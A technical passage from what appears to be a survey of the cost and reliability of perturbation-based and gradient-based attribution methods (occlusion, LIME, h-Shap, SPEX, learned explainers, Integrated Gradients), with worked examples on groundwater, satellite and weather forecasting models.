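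Hiding places and times separately takes fewer model runs, but it doesn't show which places mattered at which times. Suppose a groundwater forecast depends on snow in the north in winter and rain in the south in autumn, and each adds 0.40 independently of the other. Hiding the north in all seasons lowers the forecast by 0.40, and so does hiding the south in all seasons, or hiding winter or autumn in both regions. The four scores would be the same if the north mattered in autumn and the south in winter, or if all four combinations contributed 0.20 each.

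Separate scores are sufficient if every place has the same pattern over time. For an additive model, the score of a combination is then:

score(place, period) = score(place) × score(period) / total change

In the groundwater example, the formula gives 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.20 for the north in winter. The analyst can check this with one more run that hides only the north in winter. The forecast falls by 0.40, so the formula is wrong here.

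In *What's Behind This Water Table Depth Forecasting?* (2024), Salis, Sartor and colleagues explained the predictions of a network that forecasts the groundwater level at a sensor in north-western Italy from two years of weekly weather maps. They adapted RISE to add or subtract smooth bumps of precipitation, and used it to produce a map, a timeline, and a video that scored places and weeks together. The map and the timeline took 1,000 runs each, and the video took 5,000.

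For the 27 March 2022 forecast, the influential places stayed almost the same over time, so the video added nothing to the map and the timeline. For the 25 December 2022 forecast, the influential area moved, which neither the map nor the timeline could show. In the previous winter it was in the central north, near a mountain that stores a lot of snow, and by autumn it had moved south, closer to the sensor. Salis and colleagues suggest that old snow mattered because little precipitation fell during 2022.

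The joint scores also did better in deletion tests over all 104 forecasts. Removing the highest-scoring inputs changed the forecast more when the ranking came from the video (0.503) than from the timeline (0.476) or the map (0.44). Part of this advantage comes from the video's finer ranking, since the map can only remove a place for all weeks at once. The joint explanations needed only two and a half times as many runs as the other two together, because the bumps were wide. About 95% of each bump was spread over four months, so the video could not distinguish single weeks.

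For video, an earlier study by Gaya-Morey and colleagues applied LIME separately to space and time and then merged the two results. This took less time than scoring both together, but the results were worse for videos that changed more over time.

An analyst could also use the separate scores to choose which patches and periods to test together. After the 137 runs on the minicube, testing every combination of the 8 highest-scoring patches and the 10 highest-scoring periods would take another 80 runs, for a total of two and a half minutes. This would miss a signal that passes quickly through many places, because none of those places would score highly over the whole series.

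### Splitting only the blocks that matter

Coarse-to-fine methods start with a few large blocks and divide only those that seem important, so the analyst gets small regions where they are useful without scoring small regions everywhere.

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2021) introduced a method of this kind called h-Shap. It divides an image into quarters and runs the model on all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of visible and hidden quarters, which gives the exact Shapley value of each quarter. It discards the quarters that score below a threshold and divides the others again in the same way, with the rest of the image hidden. It stops at a minimum block size.

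If *n* is the number of smallest blocks, *k* the number of them that matter, and *γ* the number of parts in each split, the method needs at most:

runs = 2^*γ* × *k* × log_*γ*(*n*)

A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 pixels, and eight rounds of quartering narrow it down to a single pixel. Finding one relevant pixel therefore takes at most 16 × 8 = 128 runs, whereas occlusion takes 65,536. If more than 512 pixels are relevant, or 0.8% of the image, the upper limit of 128 runs per relevant pixel adds up to more runs than occlusion needs. If every pixel mattered, the method would make 21,845 splits and need about 350,000 runs.

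Halving a block of space-time data along all three axes at once gives eight parts and takes 256 runs. Halving it along one axis at a time takes only four runs per split. The minicube has 4,784,128 combinations of pixel and date, so narrowing it down to a single combination takes 23 rounds of halving. If 1,000 combinations mattered, the search would need at most 92,000 runs, or about 18 hours.

h-Shap can also handle images that contain more than one copy of an object. In a blood smear with two malaria-infected cells, either cell is enough for a positive result. If the cells are in different quarters of the image, h-Shap gives each of these quarters half of the score and continues searching in both. Teneggi and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes, blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels and traffic scenes. h-Shap was ten to a hundred times faster than other Shapley methods, and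 its maps matched the known positions of the objects better.

These results depend on the strong assumption that the model gives a positive answer whenever at least one relevant block is visible. This assumption fails if the blocks are smaller than the object. When Teneggi and colleagues reduced the blocks to 5 by 5 pixels, the model could no longer recognise an infected cell from a single block, and the map was no longer useful. A weather forecast seems even less likely to meet the assumption, since a small piece of the atmosphere surrounded by baseline values is rarely enough to produce the forecast.

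A signal spread over the whole input is also a problem. Suppose all parts of an image contribute equally to a total of 1.00 and the threshold is 0.01. Each block scores 0.25 in the first round, 0.0625 in the second, 0.0156 in the third and 0.0039 in the fourth, when the method discards all of them. After 1,360 runs, it returns an empty map. With a threshold of zero, it would keep every block and lose its speed advantage.

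Opposing effects can make the search stop too early. If one half of a block raises the forecast by 0.40 and the other half lowers it by 0.40, the block scores zero and the search never tests the halves separately. This could happen with a block that contains both a warm and a cold area. Starting with smaller blocks makes such cancellation less likely but takes more runs.

### Testing blocks in more than one context

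The SHAP library's partition method also splits an image step by step, but it does not always hide everything outside a block. It divides a rectangle in half and scores each half in two contexts, with the other half visible and with it hidden, then averages the two scores. This captures some of the interactions that h-Shap misses, but the number of contexts doubles at every level. After ten levels, a block covers 1/1,024 of the image and has 1,024 contexts. Reaching one block of this size takes 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 2,046 model runs, compared with 40 for h-Shap with halving.

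Dividing the whole image to a depth of *ℓ* levels gives 2^*ℓ* blocks, each in 2^*ℓ* contexts, so the number of runs grows in proportion to 4^*ℓ*, the square of the number of blocks. For the 4,672 blocks of the minicube, this would be on the order of 20 million runs. In practice, the analyst limits the number of runs, and the method keeps splitting the block with the highest total score, using two runs per split, until it reaches that limit.

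With so few splits available, it matters where the cuts fall. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, replaced the rectangles with a binary partition tree. The tree starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of:

distance = (colour range)² × area × √perimeter

The colour term keeps different-looking areas apart, and the area term stops one region from growing much faster than the others. Building the tree requires no model runs because it depends only on the image. The method then works down from the top of the tree, so its first cuts tend to follow the outlines of objects.

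Rashid and colleagues compared the two ways of cutting on seven image tasks, with limits of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. The tree generally did better than the rectangles, and even with 100 runs it beat most of the other methods. Twenty people ranked four kinds of map by helpfulness, putting the tree's map first in 51% of cases and the rectangles' in 6%. These rankings may simply reflect a preference for clean outlines, but the tree also did better on an artificial model whose relevant pixels were known exactly.

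All of these tests used still images. A version for satellite series would need a similarity measure that covers many dates and channels. Two places that look alike also may not have the same effect on a forecast. The tree doesn't solve the cancellation problem either, because the method still decides where to split by adding up the scores in each block.

### Six grouped methods on real videos

*REVEX*, the 2024 comparison by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, shows how well explanations with large regions work in practice. Its six perturbation methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE, occlusion with a sliding block, a method that hides one region at a time, and a method that hides everything except one region. The team compared these with Grad-CAM, saliency tubes and two versions of the moving masks that follow optical flow.

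The reported total is 2,700 explanations, from ten methods, three networks and 90 videos. The actual number was presumably 2,520, because Grad-CAM and saliency tubes cannot run on TimeSformer.

LIME, Kernel SHAP and the two single-region methods used about 200 supervoxels. RISE used a 4 × 7 × 7 grid of 196 cells, and occlusion used 1,183 overlapping positions. An 80-frame video has about 4 million pixel positions, so each of 200 regions covers about 20,000 of them. A RISE cell, for example, covers 32 × 32 pixels over 20 frames.

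The table gives the average deletion and insertion scores. The insertion test starts with a blurred video and restores the highest-scoring parts first. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Each cell lists the results for TANet, TPN and TimeSformer, in that order.

| Method | Model runs | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.81 |
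| RISE | 1,000 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.67, 0.75 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,000 | 0.22, 0.18, 0.27 | 0.72, 0.69, 0.74 |
| Hiding one region | about 200 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.33 | 0.64, 0.66, 0.72 |
| Occlusion | 1,183 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.64 |
| Showing one region | about 200 | 0.43, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.53, 0.46, 0.59 |
| Saliency tubes | one forward, one backward | 0.22, 0.17, none | 0.72, 0.71, none |
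| Grad-CAM | one forward, one backward | 0.32, 0.20, none | 0.64, 0.69, none |

LIME had the best scores on all three networks, ahead of Grad-CAM. Earlier estimates suggested that with 1,000 masks and 200 regions, most of LIME's scores for individual regions would be indistinguishable from noise. Both findings can hold because these tests depend heavily on finding the few strongest regions, which stand out from the noise.

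LIME also did better than hiding one region at a time, although both used the same kind of supervoxels. This may be partly because LIME sometimes hides a region together with its duplicates, but LIME also had five times as many runs. Showing one region at a time did worst. Gaya-Morey and colleagues attribute this to heavy blurring of the input, which often kept the networks from recognising the action even when the important region was visible.

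The comparison with Grad-CAM probably favours LIME somewhat, because the tests blurred the removed parts of the video just as the perturbation methods had. Ademi and colleagues later found that explanations score best when the test fills in removed parts the same way the explanation method did.

The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. On one dataset, the team checked whether each method's highest-scoring point fell inside the box around the person. For TPN, it did so in 53% of the videos with occlusion, 33% with LIME and 10% with Grad-CAM. These figures come from only 30 videos. The box is also an imperfect standard, because a network may use relevant evidence outside it. In a video of cricket bowling, several methods highlighted the wicket, which was outside the box.

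For the timing test, the team reduced the videos to 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, because the optical-flow methods needed too much memory at full size. Grad-CAM and saliency tubes took less than five seconds per video. The perturbation methods took longer, with the time split between preparing the altered videos and running the network. Preparation time depends on the video's size and on how many regions each mask hides. An 80-frame video at full resolution has 20 times as many pixel positions as the reduced clips, so a full-size explanation would take longer than the times measured here.

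The 2024 results show that 200 regions can be enough to find the most important parts of a short video, but regions this large can't show which of their 20,000 pixel positions mattered. Halving each region's width, height and duration would give 1,600 regions, each still covering about 2,500 positions. Depending on how the model responds, LIME would then need 8 to 64 times as many masks for the same relative precision, or 8,000 to 64,000 model runs per video.

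## Using fewer or cheaper model runs

An analyst who needs regions that small can instead try to reduce the computation each run takes or learn more from each run.

### Recomputing only what a patch can reach

The altered copies in occlusion are nearly identical, so most of the computation is repeated from run to run. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, built a tool called Krypton that avoids this repetition. Krypton runs the network once on the intact image and stores the output of every layer. For each patch position, it recalculates only the part of each layer that the patch can affect and reuses the stored values for the rest.

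In a convolutional network, occluding a patch affects only a small area in the early layers. A 3-by-3 filter uses only a pixel and its immediate neighbours, so each layer widens the affected area by one pixel on every side. A patch 16 pixels wide affects an area 36 pixels wide after ten layers, which is under 3% of a 224-by-224 image. After each layer that halves the resolution, the area grows twice as fast, and in the last layers it usually covers the whole image.

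The savings therefore depend on the network. Nakandala and colleagues tested three networks on photographs and medical images 224 or 299 pixels across, moving a 16-pixel patch 4 pixels at a time. The table shows how many times faster Krypton was than batched full runs.

| Network | Exact, CPU | Exact, GPU | Approximate, CPU | Approximate, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 13.8 to 34.5 | 8.6 to 16.0 |
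| ResNet18 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 14.8 | 3.1 to 6.2 |
| Inception3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 to 8.0 | 2.3 to 4.5 |

The exact version gives the same map as ordinary occlusion. On a GPU, it made Inception3 slower because that network has many branches and the processor spent its time moving small pieces of data.

The approximate version adds two shortcuts. It stops the affected area from growing beyond a set share of each layer, and it scans the image with a large stride first, then rescans only the areas where the output fell most with the small stride. The second shortcut resembles the hierarchical splitting described earlier and can miss the same things. In the sample maps that Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues (2020) made with the two-stage scan in *Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference*, structural similarity to the exact maps was between 0.63 and 0.84. A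 score of 1 means the maps are identical, and people hardly notice a difference above 0.9.

The 2020 paper also covers time series and video. For a small network that classified movements from body sensors, exact reuse was 3.2 times faster on a CPU and no faster on a GPU. For recognising animals in trail-camera footage frame by frame, approximate reuse was 4.4 times faster on a CPU and again no faster on a GPU.

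Larger images should benefit more, since a patch of the same size then affects a smaller share of each layer. But many models that take very large inputs are not purely convolutional. If a network reads a series in order, hiding a patch at one date can change its internal state at every later date. Only results from dates before the patch are safe to reuse, which saves about half the work on average. For the satellite minicube, this would cut the time for 42,048 patches from 8.2 hours to about four. The change also spreads across the image. If the state passes through one 3-by-3 convolution per date, a 16-pixel patch in the middle of the image can affect all 128 columns after 56 dates.

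Global attention removes nearly all of the exact savings. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as small image patches. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that every token attends to every other, so adding one changes the representation of all of them. Models in which each token attends only to earlier ones are the exception, with savings similar to those for a series read in order.

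Approximate reuse is still possible. In *Eventful Transformers*, Dutson, Li and Gupta (2023) recomputed only the video tokens that had changed noticeably since the previous frame, which reduced computation by a factor of two to four with a small loss of accuracy. *Reducing Temporal Redundancy for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots, picking the most changed tokens in the first layer and recomputing only those in all later layers. This shortcut is risky for occlusion. Ignoring small changes hardly affects the label on a video frame, but it could distort the attribution for a small patch, which is itself a small change in the output.

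Sharir and Anandkumar (2023), in *Incrementally-Computable Neural Networks*, changed the network instead. They rounded the output of each attention layer to the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that small changes disappear before they spread. Their language model needed 12.1 times fewer operations after a change to a single token, and 4.7 times fewer after a typical revision of a whole document. But they had to retrain the model, and an analyst who did this to a weather model would be explaining the retrained model rather than the original. The language model's accuracy on film reviews also fell from 94.4% to 90.3%.

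### Spreading the masks evenly and stopping early

Random masks nearly repeat some combinations of regions and miss others. Quasi-random sequences cover the combinations more evenly. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses these sequences to estimate Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the regions and their interactions.

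In the example with two bright pixels, the output is 0.90 for three of the four masks and 0.20 for the fourth. Each pixel alone accounts for a third of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third. Sobol indices therefore show the interaction, which LIME's two scores of 0.35 do not. But Sobol indices have no sign, so they cannot show whether a region raised or lowered a temperature forecast.

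The usual estimator needs *N* × (*d* + 2) runs, where *N* is the number of base masks and *d* is the number of regions. With *N* = 32, that is 6,464 runs for 200 regions and 1.3 million runs for the minicube's 42,048 patches, which would take about 11 days. Even spacing reduces *N*, but the number of runs still grows with *d*. Quasi-random points also tend to lose their advantage as *d* grows, because no practical number of samples can evenly cover a space with thousands of dimensions.

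Adaptive stopping means running the masks in batches and stopping once the standard errors are small enough. If the unexplained spread is a tenth of the total change, the earlier formula for LIME gives 36 masks to detect a region that contributes 10% of the change at three standard errors, 3,600 for one that contributes 1%, and 360,000 for one that contributes 0.1%. An analyst who only needs to find the most important region can therefore stop early if one clearly dominates, but a complete map needs enough masks to resolve its weakest score. Checking after every batch also makes a false result more likely, so the threshold has to be stricter than for a single check.

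### When only a few regions matter

If almost all the regions have no effect, the analyst can find the few that matter with far fewer runs than one per region. For example, if only number 5 matters among eight regions numbered 0 to 7, three runs are enough to find it. The analyst writes each number as three binary digits, so 5 becomes 101. The first run hides every region whose first digit is 1, the second every region whose second digit is 1, and the third every region whose third digit is 1. The output changes in the first and third runs but not the second, which gives 101. The same method would find a single important region among 42,048 in 16 runs.

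When several regions matter, their digits get mixed up, but random masks and a sparse regression such as Lasso can separate them. According to compressed sensing theory, the number of runs needed is then roughly proportional to *s* × log(*d*), where *s* is the number of regions that matter and *d* is the total number of regions. If 20 of the minicube's 42,048 patches matter, *s* × log(*d*) is about 213. Real measurements need some multiple of that, and with a factor of four, the explanation would take about 850 runs, or ten minutes, compared with 8.2 hours for occlusion.

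The saving disappears when many regions matter a little. If all 42,048 patches contribute equally, *s* equals *d* and the formula gives about 448,000 runs, ten times as many as occlusion. An analyst who uses only 850 runs will still get a clean-looking map, because Lasso sets most scores to zero even if the true effects are not zero. Suppose 20 patches account for half of the total change and the rest share the other half, each contributing a little. In an additive model, the regression would find the 20 patches and show nothing elsewhere. The scores would then add up to only half of the total change, which the analyst can measure by hiding all the patches in one extra run.

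A drought forecast probably falls in between. A few months may matter much more than the others, but within those months the network may rely a little on each of many similar patches.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, extended the sparse approach to interactions. They worked with language models, where the regions are words or sentences. In a film review containing "never fails", the two words are positive only together, and methods that score words separately miss this. SPEX takes its masks from an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver repair a garbled message. Each important combination leaves a pattern in the outputs that identifies it, much as the three runs spelled out 101. The number of runs is about:

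*n* = *C* × 2^*b* × *t* × log₂(*d*)

The team set *C* = 3, *b* = 8 and *t* = 5, where *t* is roughly the largest number of regions in one combination. With 1,000 words, this gives about 38,000 runs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of regions, so 42,048 patches would take only 59,000 runs, or 11.5 hours. However, this estimate keeps *b* at 8, which makes 2^*b* only 256, and 2^*b* has to grow with the number of important effects, including those of single regions.

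*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for explanations of the same quality. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. Like OddSHAP, ProxySPEX looks for such patterns with decision trees. It then extracts the interactions directly from the trees. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) speeds up this extraction, which doesn't require running the model being explained.

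ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks better than Lasso, which stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Its largest inputs were texts of 256 to 512 words, and its image test had only 60 to 85 patches and words combined. Butler and colleagues assumed that the number of important effects grows with the length of the text, so they used between 2 and 8 times *d* × log₂(*d*) masks for an input with *d* words or patches. By that rule, the minicube's patches would need at least 1.3 million runs, which would take more than ten days. These methods find interactions that occlusion misses, but they do not reduce the computation needed for a map with tens of thousands of regions.

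### Training a second network to explain the first

A learned explainer is a network that takes the same input as the model and outputs the attributions directly. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, showed how to train one without computing any Shapley values first. Each training step draws an input and a random mask, runs the model on the masked input and compares the output with what the explainer's scores predict:

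loss = [*v*(*S*) − sum of the scores of the regions in *S*]²

Here *v*(*S*) is the output with only the regions in *S* visible, minus the output with everything hidden. If the masks follow Kernel SHAP's weights and the scores must add up to the total change, a perfect explainer would output the exact Shapley values. After training, one explanation takes about one forward pass.

The training has to pay for itself:

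break-even = training cost / (cost of one ordinary explanation − cost of one learned explanation)

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trained an explainer for a vision transformer in about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. The trained explainer took 0.016 seconds per photograph, compared with 0.86 seconds for a perturbation method and 13.6 seconds for a method that optimises each explanation separately. With training time included, it broke even with the perturbation method after about 19,000 explanations and with the optimisation method after about 1,200. These figures count elapsed time, so if the other methods ran on a single GPU, the break-even points in GPU-hours would be four times as high.

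Training can take much more computing time. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes an explainer trained on Kernel SHAP results for 1.28 million photographs. Producing those results took 91 GPU-hours, and training took another nine. Since Kernel SHAP takes only a quarter of a second per photograph, the explainer saves computing time only after 1.41 million explanations.

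Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to weather forecasting in *OperatorSHAP*. They explained networks that simulate physical processes on a grid, such as heat flow and shallow water, using an explainer designed to work at several resolutions without retraining. Training the explainer saved computation overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations. They acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many before the model changes.

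The satellite study needed only 48 explanations, but each would also take much longer with LIME or occlusion. If the explainer were as large as the forecasting network and trained on the same 27,379 minicubes, with one mask per minicube in each sweep, each step would take 0.7 seconds for the masked run and 2.1 seconds to train the explainer. Ten sweeps would then take about nine days. The explainer would make up that time after about 1,100 explanations if the alternative were LIME with a thousand masks, which takes 12 minutes per explanation, or after 26 if it were occlusion of 42,048 patches, which takes 8.2 hours.

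So a learned explainer could save time even in a small study, if ten masks per minicube are enough for it to learn 42,048 scores. Nobody can tell whether they are enough from the maps alone, because a badly trained explainer also produces plausible maps. Schinagl and colleagues, for example, retrained a classifier on photographs where every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and the classifier learned to rely on the circle. An explainer trained on the original classifier highlighted the usual features of the object instead. The circle appeared only after they refined the map with a few gradient steps through the retrained classifier.

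Checking the scores directly means computing accurate Shapley values for some test cases. *FW-Shapley* (2025) calls this impractical for high-dimensional data, and its images were only about 30 pixels across. Stiller and colleagues used up to 300,000 model runs for each reference explanation, on grids of at most 1,024 points. At the same number of runs per region, one minicube would take about 100 days.

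A faster check is to measure how well the scores predict the outputs for new masks, which takes about two hours per minicube with 10,000 masks. However, Stiller and colleagues' own results show that scores can do well on this check and still differ greatly from the reference scores. On a yes-or-no version of a simple fluid-flow problem with 1,024 grid points, a sampling method's scores explained 86% of the variance in the outputs for new masks, but their correlation with the reference scores was only 0.04. This is probably because most of the test masks hid almost everything or almost nothing, so the total change was enough to predict the output, regardless of how the scores divided that change among the grid points.

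Testing specific claims would be more informative. If the explainer gives a high score to a group of patches, the analyst can hide that group, then hide an equally large group with low scores, and compare the outputs. This takes two runs per claim but does not verify the rest of the map.

### Using gradients to choose or replace the masks

The remaining shortcuts need access to the model's gradients. In exchange, the number of runs no longer depends on the number of regions.

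The simplest one estimates what occlusion would find. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) describes a first-order approximation:

change in output ≈ sum over hidden values of gradient × (baseline − actual value)

One forward and one backward pass provide all the gradients, and scoring another patch then requires only addition. This gradient approximation assumes that hiding a patch changes the input only slightly, which is doubtful if the patch is large or is filled with black. Like occlusion, it also misses the two bright pixels, because both gradients are zero.

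Extremal perturbation searches for one mask instead of averaging over many. The analyst fixes an area, say 10% of the image, and gradient descent adjusts the mask so that the visible 10% keeps the class score as high as possible. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020) adapts the idea to video, adding a penalty that keeps the mask smooth in space and time. Its successor, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021), reports competitive results on two kinds of video network, though different versions of the same quality test ranked the methods differently.

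Each round of the search takes a forward and a backward pass, or about as much computation as three forward passes. The November 2026 video method described earlier uses 500 rounds, which take about as much computation as LIME with 1,500 masks. On the minicube, 500 rounds would take about 18 minutes, whether the mask has 64 regions or millions. Extremal perturbation repeats the search for every area, so five areas would take an hour and a half.

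The optimised mask may also depend on where the search starts. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) uses a small network to produce masks for all areas together. Different starting weights sometimes led to plausible masks that did not overlap at all. A photograph can contain several areas that are each enough to produce the classifier's output, and a series of similar satellite images probably contains more. An optimised mask shows one sufficient set of inputs, so the areas outside it may matter just as much.

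*Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2019) keeps LIME's superpixels but scores them without masks. The method, SWAG, computes a gradient for every pixel and adds up the absolute values within each superpixel, and it works the same way for supervoxels. Hartley and colleagues compared it with LIME on a video network that takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. Their best variant used guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network.

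The table shows the share of supervoxels that could be removed, highest-scoring first, before the network misclassified the video (lower is better). It also shows how often each method agreed with LIME at 1,000 masks on the most important supervoxel. The last two times are extrapolated from the first two LIME times.

| Method | Time per video | Removed before an error | Same top supervoxel |
|---|---|---|---|
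| Gradient scores | 0.13 s | 11.9% | 33% |
| LIME, 50 masks | 1.0 s | 12.1% | 24% |
| LIME, 75 masks | 1.5 s | 10.3% | 30% |
| LIME, 500 masks | about 10 s | 5.9% | 62% |
| LIME, 1,000 masks | about 20 s | 5.5% | 100% |

The gradient scores were about as good as LIME with 50 to 100 masks and took roughly a tenth of the time, but LIME with 1,000 masks was clearly better. The gradient method makes only one pass, so more computing time cannot improve it. It could be useful as a first step to select which supervoxels to test with masks. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, as with Sobol indices.

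### Running the masks in parallel

Nakandala and colleagues call occlusion "embarrassingly parallel" because no run depends on the result of another. The same is true of any method whose masks are fixed in advance, including LIME, RISE and SPEX. With 500 A100s, the 8.2-hour explanation of a minicube would take about a minute, but it would still use 8.2 hours of GPU time, so renting the GPUs would cost about the same. Methods that use earlier results, such as ShapleyOG and the optimised masks, must finish each round before starting the next.

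One processor can also handle several altered copies at once, but Nakandala and colleagues found that this batching alone made occlusion less than twice as fast, even with small images. Batching helps mainly when a single input is too small to use the processor's full capacity, which is rarely the case with a large input.

Memory limits the batch size. At four bytes per value, a colour photograph takes 0.6 megabytes. A minicube with 292 dates and all 67 channels takes 1.3 gigabytes, so an A100 with 80 gigabytes could hold at most about 60 copies, and far fewer once the network's intermediate results are stored too. Storing one intact copy and only the changed parts of the others would help. Krypton reduced peak memory by up to 58% this way, but this again depends on the changes staying local.

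The largest models need several chips for a single run. A 15-day forecast with WeatherNext 3 takes 6.3 minutes on four TPUs. An explanation with a thousand masks needs a thousand such runs. Running them all in parallel would still take 6.3 minutes, but it would require 4,000 TPUs and use 420 chip-hours.

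## Gradient methods: one backward pass for all inputs

Unlike running the masks in parallel, gradient methods can reduce the total computing time, but they require access to the model's derivatives. One forward pass followed by one backward pass gives the derivative of the scalar target with respect to every input value, whether there are three or 43 million.

### Three inputs, forwards and backwards

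Take a model that computes *y* = (*a* × *b* + *c*)² from three inputs. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the forward pass has three steps:

- *u* = *a* × *b* = 6
- *v* = *u* + *c* = 7
- *y* = *v*² = 49

The derivative for *a* is the rate at which *y* changes as *a* changes. We can measure it by finite differences, which means changing *a* slightly and running the model again. Raising *a* from 2 to 2.001 raises *y* to about 49.042, so the rate is about 42. Doing the same for *b* and *c* gives about 28 and 14. Like occlusion, this takes four runs, one on the original input and one for each altered value.

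The backward pass gets the same numbers by starting at the output:

1. Since *y* = *v*², *y* changes 2*v* = 14 times as fast as *v*.
2. Since *v* = *u* + *c*, a change in *u* or *c* changes *v* by the same amount. The derivative is 14 for both, which settles *c*.
3. Since *u* = *a* × *b*, *u* changes 3 times as fast as *a* and 2 times as fast as *b*. Their derivatives are 14 × 3 = 42 and 14 × 2 = 28.

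The backward pass calculates the 14 once and uses it for all three inputs, whereas finite differences repeat the whole calculation for each input. Every forward step has a matching backward step of similar size, so the two passes together take a few times as long as one forward pass.

Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that the smallest calculation of all of a polynomial's derivatives is at most five times the size of the smallest calculation of the polynomial itself, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states their theorem. Until the 1980s, it had seemed obvious that computing *n* derivatives would take *n* times as long as computing the function, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation.

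*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that, for computer programs in general, backpropagation takes at most six times as many operations as the original program, and typically two to three times as many. In its timing test on a formula from physics, finite differences took about 7 times as long as the formula itself with 8 variables, and about 29 times as long with 50. Backpropagation took about twice as long as the formula in both cases.

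Many networks contain functions with kinks, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These functions have no ordinary derivative at the kink, but *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) proves that a generalised derivative can still be computed, and that the ratio of the computation it needs to the computation needed to evaluate the function does not depend on the number of inputs.

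The occlusion estimates assumed that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, so one gradient takes as long as three forward passes. That ratio comes from training, which also needs derivatives for the network's weights. Attribution needs only the derivatives for the inputs, so if the software skips the weights, the backward pass takes roughly as long as the forward pass, and one gradient takes about as long as two forward passes. The estimates below keep the factor of three, which slightly favours perturbation methods.

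Meteorologists used such derivatives long before they adopted neural networks. An adjoint model carries derivatives backwards through a physics-based forecast and shows which parts of the initial state most affect, say, the strength of a storm. People have to write and maintain an adjoint model for each forecasting system, whereas machine-learning software produces the backward pass automatically.

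### From a single gradient to Integrated Gradients

A derivative describes the response to a very small change, but hiding part of the input is usually a large change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the derivative is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The two bright pixels from the earlier example have zero derivatives for the same reason.

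Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative over the whole way from the baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*:

attribution of input *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × integral from 0 to 1 of [∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)] d*α*

Here *f* is the scalar target and *α* is the fraction of the path travelled. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average derivative is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives an attribution of 1.

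The attributions always add up to the total change in the output:

sum of all attributions = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)

This property is called completeness. If the two bright pixels are equally bright and the model treats them alike, each gets half of the 0.70 drop, as with LIME and Shapley values.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ when the inputs are unequal. Suppose a plant's growth equals its supply of water or light, whichever is smaller, and it has 1 unit of water and 3 of light. Integrated Gradients follows the straight path from zero to these values. Water is always the smaller supply along this path, so only water has a nonzero derivative, and it gets the full attribution of 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same minimum function and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer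 one result.

They also proved that the straight path is the only one that always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions. Sarpong and Commey point out that this proof and later ones restrict the kind of attribution method and the choice of path in advance. The proofs therefore don't show that Integrated Gradients describes a model better than Shapley values do.

### How many steps are enough

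Software approximates the integral with an average over a limited number of points, called steps, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The number of steps needed depends on how unevenly the derivatives change along the path. It does not directly depend on the number of inputs, because the path is one-dimensional however many values change along it. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested 20 to 300 steps.

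Completeness lets the analyst check the attributions by comparing their sum with the actual change in the output, which takes only two forward passes to measure.

In October 2026, Lucatelli and colleagues applied this check to their weather model with 4.8 million input values, using the average of each field as the baseline. For the 50 targets that the model predicted worst, four steps recovered a median of 96% of the change. The share varied widely and sometimes missed the full change by more than the 5% limit that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. Lucatelli and colleagues made four steps the default in their tool to keep it fast, but recommend eight when a graphics processor is available.

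In a forecast for a point in Louisiana six hours after Hurricane Laura made landfall in 2020, four steps recovered 99.42% of the change for temperature and 98.8% for rainfall. Using 64 steps recovered 99.99%.

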